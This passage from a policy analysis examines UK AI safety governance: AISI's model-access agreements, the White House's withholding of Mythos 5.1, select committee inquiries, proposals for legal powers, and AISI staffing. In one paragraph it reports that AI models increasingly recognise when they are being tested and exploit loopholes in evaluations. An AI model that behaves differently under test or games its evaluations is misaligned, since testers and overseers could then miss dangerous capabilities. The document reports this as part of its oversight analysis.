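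It is unclear what officials did with the answers or whether the work continued after DSIT was abolished. Unlike the white paper, the call proposed no policy, so there is no draft to compare with a final version. The subject has become more pressing since January, given Geoffrey Irving's concern that hostile states could steal unreleased models.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park wanted a shared account of what scientists know about advanced AI. This led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

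More than 30 people write the report, under two lead writers and a leader for each chapter. They send early drafts to outside specialists and then combine the chapters. A panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations reviews this draft, along with senior researchers and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, so governments can object to a passage but cannot remove it. By contrast, governments approve the policymakers' summaries of the UN's climate science reports line by line.

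The secretariat supporting this work had 14 members for the 2026 edition, nine from AISI and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. British officials therefore helped to organise a report that British ministers received as outside advice, although the writers had full control of its content. AISI survived the end of DSIT, so its part of the secretariat presumably did too, but plans for a third edition are unclear.

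The organisers also decide which experts are relevant when they set the report's scope. For 2026 they narrowed it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. A specialist in AI's energy use therefore had much less to contribute than in 2025.

The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues wanted to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that do not work, but if it waits for firm evidence, people may be seriously harmed first. Scientists can describe both dangers, but how much risk a country should accept is not a scientific question. Leaving out recommendations also has a diplomatic advantage, though Bengio and colleagues do not mention it. China and the European Union both nominated experts, and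 any recommendation they could both endorse would probably be too vague to use.

As with AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, ministers do not have to respond to the *International AI Safety Report*. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Narayan called the report "an essential tool for policymakers" but did not name a decision based on it. An expert witness had already complained to a parliamentary committee that the government had no comprehensive plan for the risks in its "own International AI Safety Report", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. It is unclear whether any UK decision is based on the report. Officials may well use it as background when they brief ministers, but there would be little public record of this.

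Bengio and colleagues warn in the report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss a dangerous capability before release. This ought to affect how much ministers rely on AISI's results. The report is also slow to produce, which limits its use in a crisis. The 2026 edition came out several months before AI agents attacked real organisations that summer, so it could not cover those attacks.

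### AISI's research grants

AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, pays for work on keeping AI systems under human control. AISI publishes the problems it wants solved, and academics propose ways to solve them. By comparing the proposals, AISI staff learn which ideas specialists take seriously, while the academics learn what the government needs to know. This exchange can last for months or years, whereas people who respond to a consultation may not hear from the department again.

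Grants are a less useful way for researchers to tell AISI that it has asked the wrong question, because proposals outside the published topics are unlikely to win money and researchers may not want to criticise a body that might fund their next project. Grants also pay only for research, so academics still have to comment on draft laws in their own time. AISI kept its research role after moving to the Cabinet Office, but it is unclear how much of its new Budget money will go to people outside it.

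### How select committees get an answer

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that investigates subjects it chooses. It invites written evidence, questions witnesses in public and publishes a report with recommendations. The government has to reply in writing, by convention within about two months, but it can reject every recommendation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. It took written evidence until 5 September, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* describes a hearing at which expert witnesses warned that AI could spread harms very widely. The committee later heard from regulators, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and finally from Narayan. Its members could therefore put other witnesses'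 arguments to him, as Baroness Chakrabarti did when she asked about risks in the design of AI.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* argues that current law applies mainly when somebody uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop it from going on sale. The committee therefore wanted an AI bill, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single AI regulator to enforce it.

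The Information Commissioner's Office was less critical of the existing law, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). But it was speaking about its own field, where it already has strong powers, while the committee was looking for gaps between fields. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) raise more practical objections in *AI & Human Rights*: a single regulator might not know enough about how AI works in hospitals or law firms, and a new act would take time to draft. They expected the government to reply by 14 November, but it is unclear whether it did.

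Bad timing weakened a good recommendation from an earlier inquiry. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee studied AI governance from October 2022 to May 2024. In August 2023 it pressed ministers to say whether and when they would legislate, and they replied that AI did not need its own law. The committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* announced the final report, in which the committee still supported using existing regulators but told the next government to be ready to legislate.

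The committee also asked for criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. It wanted ministers to review their approach every quarter and report to Parliament. The proposal was sensible because DSIT had promised to legislate once it was confident, which let the government delay indefinitely. But this was the committee's last report before a general election, and the ministers who had made the promise lost office that July.

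The government's replies to committees can leave questions unanswered. In June 2026 the same committee published a report on digital government, and the government's reply was public by October. Ministers agreed to plan a taskforce on old computer systems by the end of the year, but declined to identify departments that lacked basic data protections. They also did not engage with the recommendation for a very senior chief digital officer, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The report was not about AI safety, but a reply on that subject could be evasive in much the same way. Even an evasive reply gives MPs something specific to pursue, and Dame Chi Onwurah called on the government to revisit this one.

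A committee chair can request answers by letter instead of waiting months for a report. Onwurah gave Narayan two weeks to answer her September questions about the Hugging Face attack and told him she intended to publish his reply.

### Which committee covers AI now

Until July 2026 Onwurah's committee examined DSIT's work, including AI policy. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), MPs were due in September to rename the committee the Science and Technology Committee and limit its official remit to the Government Office for Science. The Business and Trade Committee would become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and examine BIST. Both committees have since used their new names.

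Neither remit obviously includes AISI or AI strategy, which are now in the Cabinet Office. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally examines that department, but it is unclear whether the committee has taken on AI. Narayan also has a post in BIST, so the business committee has good reason to question him. Committees can still look at AI, but one with a clear duty to follow AISI would build up knowledge of its work and notice when a promise had lapsed.

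Onwurah's committee held a hearing on DSIT's abolition on 15 September, the day after the planned vote. Its notice, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists six witnesses from think tanks, scientific bodies and the start-up industry, but no minister or official. Research Agenda reported that Burnham had also abolished the Cabinet's Digital and Technology Committee that month. Ministers then had no committee specifically for technology until 30 November, when he announced the one on AI at a Liaison Committee hearing.

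The Business and Trade Committee has gone furthest in practice. Its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records that it questioned Narayan and two other ministers on 8 July. The committee also took evidence from AI developers and from former employees, who described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

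Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training and delay or forbid a release, for example if AISI found a serious flaw three days before launch. AISI could remain a scientific body, though developers might be less open with it. It is unclear how the government will respond.

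### Unequal capacity to respond

Companies can usually spare more staff for this than charities or universities can, and they can share the work through trade associations. When the government asked about secure AI infrastructure, techUK invited members to give their views in an hour-long online discussion, so a company could contribute without writing anything (techUK's *Member roundtable* (2026)). By contrast, one academic submission to the human rights inquiry, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026), is 37 pages long.

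The white paper consultation gives the objection some support. Industry and smaller businesses sent 169 of the 359 responses, while research organisations and charities sent 67. But the industry figure includes trade unions, and a business with ten employees is unlikely to have policy staff. DSIT warned that the respondents might not represent public opinion.

Counting responses is also a poor way to measure influence. A response from a developer with a large policy team counts the same as one from a charity whose director wrote it in their spare time. Several creative organisations sent identical or nearly identical responses about copyright, so a campaign can raise the total with few staff. DSIT also held 28 one-to-one meetings, and a list of who got them would be better evidence of influence than the table.

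The figures are better evidence that participation was unequal than that companies got the policy they wanted. The government kept its approach, which Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported, according to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. But ministers had proposed this approach before they consulted anyone, and their main change was to argue for binding rules on companies like these four.

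In 2024 the Commons science committee worried that regulators had far less money than the AI developers they might have to challenge. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators made much the same complaint to the human rights committee in February 2026. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, so each may have to find its own specialists.

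Organisers who choose their contributors can correct some of the imbalance. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* thanks about 30 civil-society organisations and 18 from industry for reviewing it. Departments could also pay small organisations for their time, much as DSIT's fellowship scheme reimbursed employers, but this would put officials in the awkward position of choosing which of their critics to fund.

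## Independence from developers, foreign governments and ministers

AISI's scientists work for the ministers they advise, and they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Academics don't need a company's agreement to criticise it in a consultation response. Ministers still present AISI's findings as independent. In the government's April 2026 *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, they wrote that AISI let the government have an "independently verified, robust assessment" of what current models could do.

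That is fair if it means that AISI runs its own tests and does not simply repeat what companies say about themselves. But AISI can do that and still need other people's permission to do its work. At present, a developer can withhold evidence, a foreign government can stop AISI from getting it, and a minister can change AISI's remit or suppress its results. AISI missed out on an important model in September 2026, probably because of decisions by both the model's developer and the US government. Nobody has shown that a minister has suppressed a result.

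### Agreements with developers

AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work under way in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they were helping AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, to test and strengthen the companies' safeguards. AISI had written a few weeks earlier that developers were giving it deep access to their systems. The agreements continued after DSIT ended, and AISI was still receiving models under them in October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

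Developers have good reasons to take part. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Xander Davies of AISI's red team said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A company gets help from skilled attackers it did not have to recruit, and can tell its customers that a government has tested its model. It may also hope that voluntary testing will make ministers less keen on compulsory testing.

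None of this obliges a company to continue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In practice, a developer can decide which models AISI sees, how long before release it sees them, and whether any safeguards are turned off. It is unclear whether the agreements require a developer to give notice before it stops sharing models.

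Access can change quickly, as AISI found with Anthropic's Mythos models. In April 2026 AISI was among the first organisations outside the US to test Claude Mythos Preview. In June, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, before their release. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI had no legal right to see either Mythos model.

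Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. In the answer quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help to keep people safe, but he did not say whether AISI would get the model. Anthropic was still open to some outside scrutiny. That same day it promised an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI "wide-ranging access", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A voluntary system can therefore lead to serious testing without the British government's involvement.

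Ministers also sign partnership agreements with AI companies, partly to help the economy. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced one with Anthropic in February 2025. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's new Sovereign AI unit was responsible for the agreement, and the two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he looked forward to exploring how its Claude models could help government agencies, and promised in the same statement to keep working with AISI. DSIT also wanted agreements with other leading AI companies.

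A partnership could help AISI, because a company that wants the government as a customer has a reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers. But it also gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with the company. If AISI had found serious flaws in Claude that spring, the warning would have gone to the secretary of state who was trying to bring Claude into public services. There is no evidence that this softened any finding, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* did not name the models, which was convenient for the companies and for any minister hoping to sign an agreement with one.

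It is unclear who manages the Anthropic partnership now that DSIT has gone. The Cabinet Office is responsible both for AISI and for getting the public sector to use AI, so the reorganisation did not remove the conflict. Some personal ties are also close. Matt Clifford, Starmer's former AI adviser, has taken a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a government research funding agency, as Onwurah noted in her letter published by UK Parliament.

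### The White House and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic may not have been free to share Mythos 5.1 with AISI, because the US government had spent much of 2026 taking more control over who could use American models. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June a US Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also agreed to limit its next release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

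The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later eased, but the White House kept its influence. By August, developers needed US government approval for their lists of trusted partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, although an official said participation was "voluntary". The White House also planned to show its new framework for evaluating models only to the companies involved. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that this would leave American allies unsure how the framework worked.

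The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. According to a later Financial Times report, relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, some British officials suspected after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 that Washington had asked the company to keep the model from AISI, but they had no confirmation.

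The table lists the main claims about September and October and who made them. It draws on The Indian Express, Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Claim | Who made it |
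|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| September | AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 but had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| 24 September | The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US had tested them | Unnamed sources, speaking to Politico |
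| 25 September | Politico's report was correct | An unnamed British official, speaking to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Trump administration had reversed its decision | The Telegraph |
| 12 October | AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister |

AISI's director confirmed in writing that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The White House request is less certain but probably real. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Politico's sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, and the British official also supported the story. The US official defended the request, telling Politico that the companies were American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment rather than deny it.

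Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the White House's request, which does not establish that the request was why it withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had launched the model more than three weeks before the story came out, and it is unclear when the White House made the request. The connection is plausible, because Anthropic said at the launch that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access, including some abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic in a month, but Mythos 5.1 is the only model named in the reports.

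The American official's claim about "every" new model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's record, since AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release. Perhaps American testers went first each time and finished early enough for AISI to test the models too. In that case the White House was asking for a delay, not a ban. But a delay can do much of the same damage, because testing before release is meant to find problems while the developer still has time to fix them.

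The British government would not discuss the request on the record. It said AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and leading companies, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who was in New York that week to promote AISI and present Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between countries developing AI. Other governments might reasonably question how frank Britain could be about American models if it needed American permission to test them.

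Narayan's statement of 12 October was good news, but it left the extent of AISI's access unclear. The only model he named was Google's, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so AISI may have been testing other models throughout. ITPro reported that AISI had "once again" received access to major US models before release, but it is unclear whether these included Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph's account of a reversal would explain the change, but representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the story.

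Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be cautious, because if the Telegraph's story is correct, the White House lifted the restriction as informally as it had imposed it and could reimpose it just as easily.

### What ministers can change

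The AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a legal entity separate from the government, and it describes itself on the government's website as part of the Cabinet Office. Ministers founded it with a policy paper, renamed it in a speech and moved it to another department with an announcement, all without needing a vote in Parliament.

Kyle announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to DSIT's press release, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime. Loss of human control also stayed in the remit. In his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control", and called losing control of advanced systems potentially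 catastrophic.

Ministers said little else had changed. Kyle said AISI's work "won't change", and the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) described the new name as better reflecting the priorities AISI's staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start.

This is mostly true, but the original remit was broader than it suggests. In the institute's founding paper, DSIT wanted it to build "sociotechnical infrastructure" for understanding advanced AI, which implies studying people and institutions as well as machines. DSIT also wrote of "human flourishing" as well as public safety. AISI kept some of this breadth after the renaming, with a research agenda that still covered AI's wider effects on society.

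Finding a dangerous flaw before release prevents harm whatever the institute is called, so GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* seems to overstate the change. A better objection to dropping work on bias is that a model that treats some people unfairly can do harm in ordinary use, without any criminal or enemy state. AISI's early access would have been useful for finding such problems.

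Kyle answered that DSIT dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are trustworthy). That division of labour was reasonable in 2025, because experts on biological weapons are not usually experts on discrimination, and staying out of arguments about free speech probably made it easier for AISI to work with politicians of different parties. But Burnham abolished DSIT 17 months later, and it is unclear which department, if any, has taken over the work on bias.

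The Munich speech also showed that a minister can directly decide what AISI tests and who sees the results. Kyle said he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from every country. He added that the government could not discuss these results publicly but would share them with its allies. He may have had good reasons for secrecy, since publishing a test of a foreign model could reveal what British intelligence knows or cause a diplomatic row.

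Kyle told Onwurah in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025) that he would continue to update both Houses on AISI's work. But he was business secretary by the following January, and such a promise does not bind the next minister.

A minister would find it hard to hide an alarming result, because the developer would usually have a copy, as would the US government if CAISI had helped with the test, and staff could resign in protest. Delaying publication for a few months or approving a vague summary would be easier, and outsiders might never notice. Burnham did let the public see one uncomfortable message, AISI's letter of November 2026, but it supported his own call for guardrails. In it, AISI's directors told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace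 human control, calls for global action*.

### Would a legal power secure access?

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* called on the government to keep that promise, ban the development of superintelligence (AI smarter than humans) and consider making AISI the regulator. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed a similar call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules. In October 2026 Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but did not commit to a bill on frontier AI.

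A power to demand access to models is a more modest proposal. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Sound advice about frontier AI needs evidence that only developers can provide.
2. Developers can withdraw that evidence if access is voluntary.
3. A legal power to demand access would secure it.

Parliament should therefore create such a power, for AISI or for a regulator that works with it.

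AISI needs developers' evidence, though it could do useful work without it. It can test open-weight models without permission, and other models once they are on sale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has a chance to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers, but they also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, which depend on those relationships. If AISI lost access, the regulators who oversee AI in each sector would lose out too. A minister explained in the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* that AISI's findings inform these regulators under the government's approach.

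De Zoete was more optimistic in his September letter, writing that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", so missing one did not leave it ignorant of what AI could do. This is a good point about capabilities, because rival developers often reach similar levels within months of each other. It applies much less to safeguards, which AISI found to depend mostly on how much effort each company puts in. By testing GPT-6 Astra, AISI could learn roughly how well the best models hack, but not whether Mythos 5.1 would refuse to help a criminal. That gap matters because Anthropic had relaxed the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for its approved users.

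The events of September show that AISI can lose access to models, but they are weaker evidence that the voluntary agreements were the cause. Leading developers had shared models with AISI for more than two years without a legal duty. If the White House asked Anthropic to wait, the company was following its own government's wishes and might have done so whatever British law required. In June, OpenAI had accepted restrictions that it openly disliked.

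The claim that a legal power would secure access is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Parliament can pass a law that covers foreign companies, but British courts can enforce it only against companies with staff, property or business within their reach. An unreleased model may exist only on servers in America. If the US government used export controls to forbid a developer from sharing it, a British order would require the developer to break American law. A company based in San Francisco would almost certainly obey the US government. British courts could more easily enforce an order against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

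The European Union's experience is not encouraging. It has an AI law and a much larger market than Britain's, but its cyber-security agency, ENISA, still did not get Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos in late May 2026. Negotiations over what ENISA would get then took months, and the White House's restrictions complicated them. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September but would not receive Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). This does not prove that legal powers fail, since the European Commission does not appear to have used any and credited "constructive engagement".

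Supporters of a legal power can best answer the problem of jurisdiction by proposing that Britain require developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in the UK. Britain would not need any power over American data centres to do this. A company planning a worldwide launch would probably prefer a few weeks of testing to losing its British customers. The requirement might work well for a mass-market product, but it would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers.

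Ministers would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. If a developer refused, British firms would lack a tool that their foreign competitors could use, and the government has made AI adoption one of its main economic aims. Kyle told an audience in Munich that AISI's testing was "not a barrier to market access", but carrying out the threat would make it one. The threat would be stronger if several countries made it together. Burnham wants the G20 to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, as 10 Downing Street announced in November. But the US is a member of the G20, and Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

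Forcing developers to give access could also make the tests worse. A developer can now give AISI a version of a model with fewer safeguards, explain how it works and have its engineers answer questions. If the law required access, the developer's lawyers might hand over only what the law specified. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI's staff have reason to worry about losing the trust of the developers they depend on.

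This worry is easy to exaggerate. Drug companies give regulators large amounts of data because they cannot sell a medicine otherwise, and the two still work together. A law could also leave the existing agreements in place and allow an order only when a developer refused. If a separate regulator issued the order and passed the model to AISI, the scientists would not have to threaten the companies whose engineers' help they need. The regulator could act against a developer that withdrew for commercial reasons, but it would be unlikely to overcome a US government ban.

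Another way to protect access is to depend less on American companies. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology firms, as reported in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. By June the government was promising £1.6 billion for Britain's own AI capabilities, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware. British developers would be easier to regulate, and a strong chip industry might give ministers bargaining power. But this will take years, and AISI needs to test models that American companies are building now.

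Parliament could do more about AISI's independence from ministers, because that would not require a foreign company or government to cooperate. One model is the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. An Act of Parliament sets out its duties, and the Chancellor cannot tell it what to conclude. A similar law for AISI could fix its broad purpose, require it to publish at least a summary of its main findings, and make ministers explain to Parliament why they had withheld anything else. The law would need exceptions for results that could help an attacker, and a minister could abuse those exceptions. It would also have to avoid a detailed list of risks, because Parliament might take years to add one that AISI's scientists had just discovered.

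## Staffing and speed

Even if AISI had a legal right to test models and protection from ministers, it would still need people who can run the tests. Those people can earn far more elsewhere, and their knowledge of AI can be out of date within months.

### What AISI pays

AISI pays its researchers well for the civil service but poorly compared with AI companies. The civil service medians in the table come from Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics*. The AISI figures come from AISI's job advertisements for *Strategy Lead* and *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, and the company figure comes from a New York Times article that The Star republished.

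| Post or group | Annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Median civil servant | £37,820 | April 2026 |
| Median at grades 6 and 7, just below the senior civil service | £65,830 | April 2026 |
| Median senior civil servant | £95,540 | April 2026 |
| AISI strategy lead | £54,415 to £64,995 | Early 2026 |
| AISI researcher, lowest advertised level | £65,000 to £75,000 | September 2026 |
| AISI researcher, highest advertised level | £145,000 | September 2026 |
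| Packages that AISI staff turned down at AI companies | "Multimillion-dollar" | May 2026 |

A researcher at the top of AISI's scale earns about 50% more than the median senior civil servant. The company figure is vague, and companies probably don't make offers that large to every engineer. But the newspaper converts £145,000 to about $195,000, so even a $2 million package would be about ten times as much.

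An adviser who joins the government may have to give up shares as well as a higher salary. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right.

AISI narrows the gap by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the allowance is normal pay that staff can spend as they like. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, for a total of £145,000. AISI pays an employer pension contribution of 28.97% on the base only, which at this level is about £21,600 a year, roughly half of what it would be on the full salary.

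AISI's top salary has not kept up with pay elsewhere in government. It was already £145,000 in 2025, including a base of £68,770, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*. AISI has since raised the base by 8% and cut the allowance by the same sum in pounds, which improves a recruit's pension but not their take-home pay. The median civil service salary rose by 6% in the year to April 2026.

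Short stays are another way to attract people who would not accept a government salary for a whole career. People on secondment work for AISI temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere, and civil servants from other departments can come on similar loans. AISI also uses consulting contracts. A fixed-term contract sets an end date, whereas AISI's 2025 advertisement for a *Research Director* set only a minimum stay of 12 months. AISI said it would consider paying more than £145,000 for that post. Some recruits told the New York Times that their time at AISI was a "tour of duty".

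A researcher who leaves after a year takes a lot of knowledge with them. But short stays also have an advantage in this field, because someone who has just arrived from an AI company knows more about how it builds models now than someone who left it three years ago.

Security and hiring rules, as well as money, can limit whom AISI recruits. It can hire researchers of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but its September biology post required Developed Vetting, a high-level security clearance that usually requires about ten years of UK residence. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, said that such rules can stop foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. He also thought that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels, though well meant, could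 miss people with rare technical skills. AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the interviews and oversight.

Even so, AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for AISI, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it was his favourite job so far. He had expected to give up safety research to advise on policy, but found much more scope for independent research than he had thought possible outside a company. His account is good evidence that AISI can recruit excellent people without matching company pay, though it doesn't show how many others were deterred from applying by the salary.

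### Who leaves

The civil service has long had trouble keeping people in one job. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) measures turnover by counting both people who leave government and people who move between departments. Turnover fell from 12.7% in 2023-24 to 8.9% in 2024-25, mostly because fewer people changed department. The think tank warns against concluding that the problem is solved, since recruitment freezes had probably left fewer jobs to move to. Officials still often have to change jobs to get a pay rise. The digital profession is an exception because its best performers can earn more each year in the same role.

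A second *Civil Service Statistics* article (Markson, 2026) gives a leaving rate of 6.9% for 2025-26, the lowest in five years. This rate counts only people who left the civil service altogether, so it is not a continuation of the earlier fall. Only 3.1% of civil servants resigned.

Turnover is a bigger problem among the senior officials who decide what ministers see. About a third of them left or changed roles in 2022-23, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*. An AISI researcher might spend months teaching a senior official how to read an evaluation, then have to start again with their successor. Senior officials' pay has fallen 24% in real terms since 2010, and the Senior Salaries Review Body (2026) has recommended letting them move up the pay scale without changing jobs.

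The government is also paying some staff to leave. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that 33 departments and other public bodies had sought funding for 8,586 exits, at an estimated cost of £536 million. The Cabinet Office planned to cut 1,200 people, and 405 took voluntary exit in 2025-26, just before AISI arrived. There is no sign that the cuts were meant to include AISI's researchers, but the Institute for Government notes that good people can also leave through such schemes.

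It is unclear how AISI's turnover and vacancies compare, though its leadership changed quickly in 2026. Beaumont and Leung left their posts, and Irving announced in May that he would step down as chief scientist and return to California, where he planned to start a non-profit research organisation. Irving gave family reasons and Leung gave personal ones, so higher pay might not have kept either of them. Both agreed to continue advising AISI, so it retains some of their knowledge.

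### Translating results for ministers

AISI's strategy team, which had nine members in early 2026, does much of the work of turning test results into advice that ministers can use. The strategy lead it was recruiting would write advice and parliamentary briefings for ministers, "translating between AISI's technical work and political/policy audiences". Applicants had to prepare a ministerial briefing of at most two pages on an AI issue and defend their choices at interview. AISI encouraged them to use AI for the briefing, but asked which model they had used and what they had typed.

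AISI's researchers sometimes need a change in the law before they can run a test, and the strategy team had recently worked on reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, which covers hacking, and to the rules on testing for explicit material. Researchers, in turn, help policy officials directly. In his first days at AISI, Irving checked the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises by AI companies. Wallich and a colleague trained more than 400 civil servants in what frontier AI can do. This should make translation easier, because the people receiving the advice can ask better questions.

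AISI wanted "a seasoned Whitehall operator" as strategy lead, but new entrants would normally start at £54,415, over £10,000 less than its lowest-paid researcher in September. AI companies compete less for such people, which explains the difference. It still seems a mistake to economise on a job that determines whether ministers understand the research. The strategy team also has to secure political support for AISI, which gives its members a reason to make findings sound useful to ministers, and perhaps to delay unwelcome ones.

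In May 2026, AISI reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated cyber attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. An official in a hurry might tell a minister that "AI can hack networks", leaving out that the attack was simulated and that most attempts failed.

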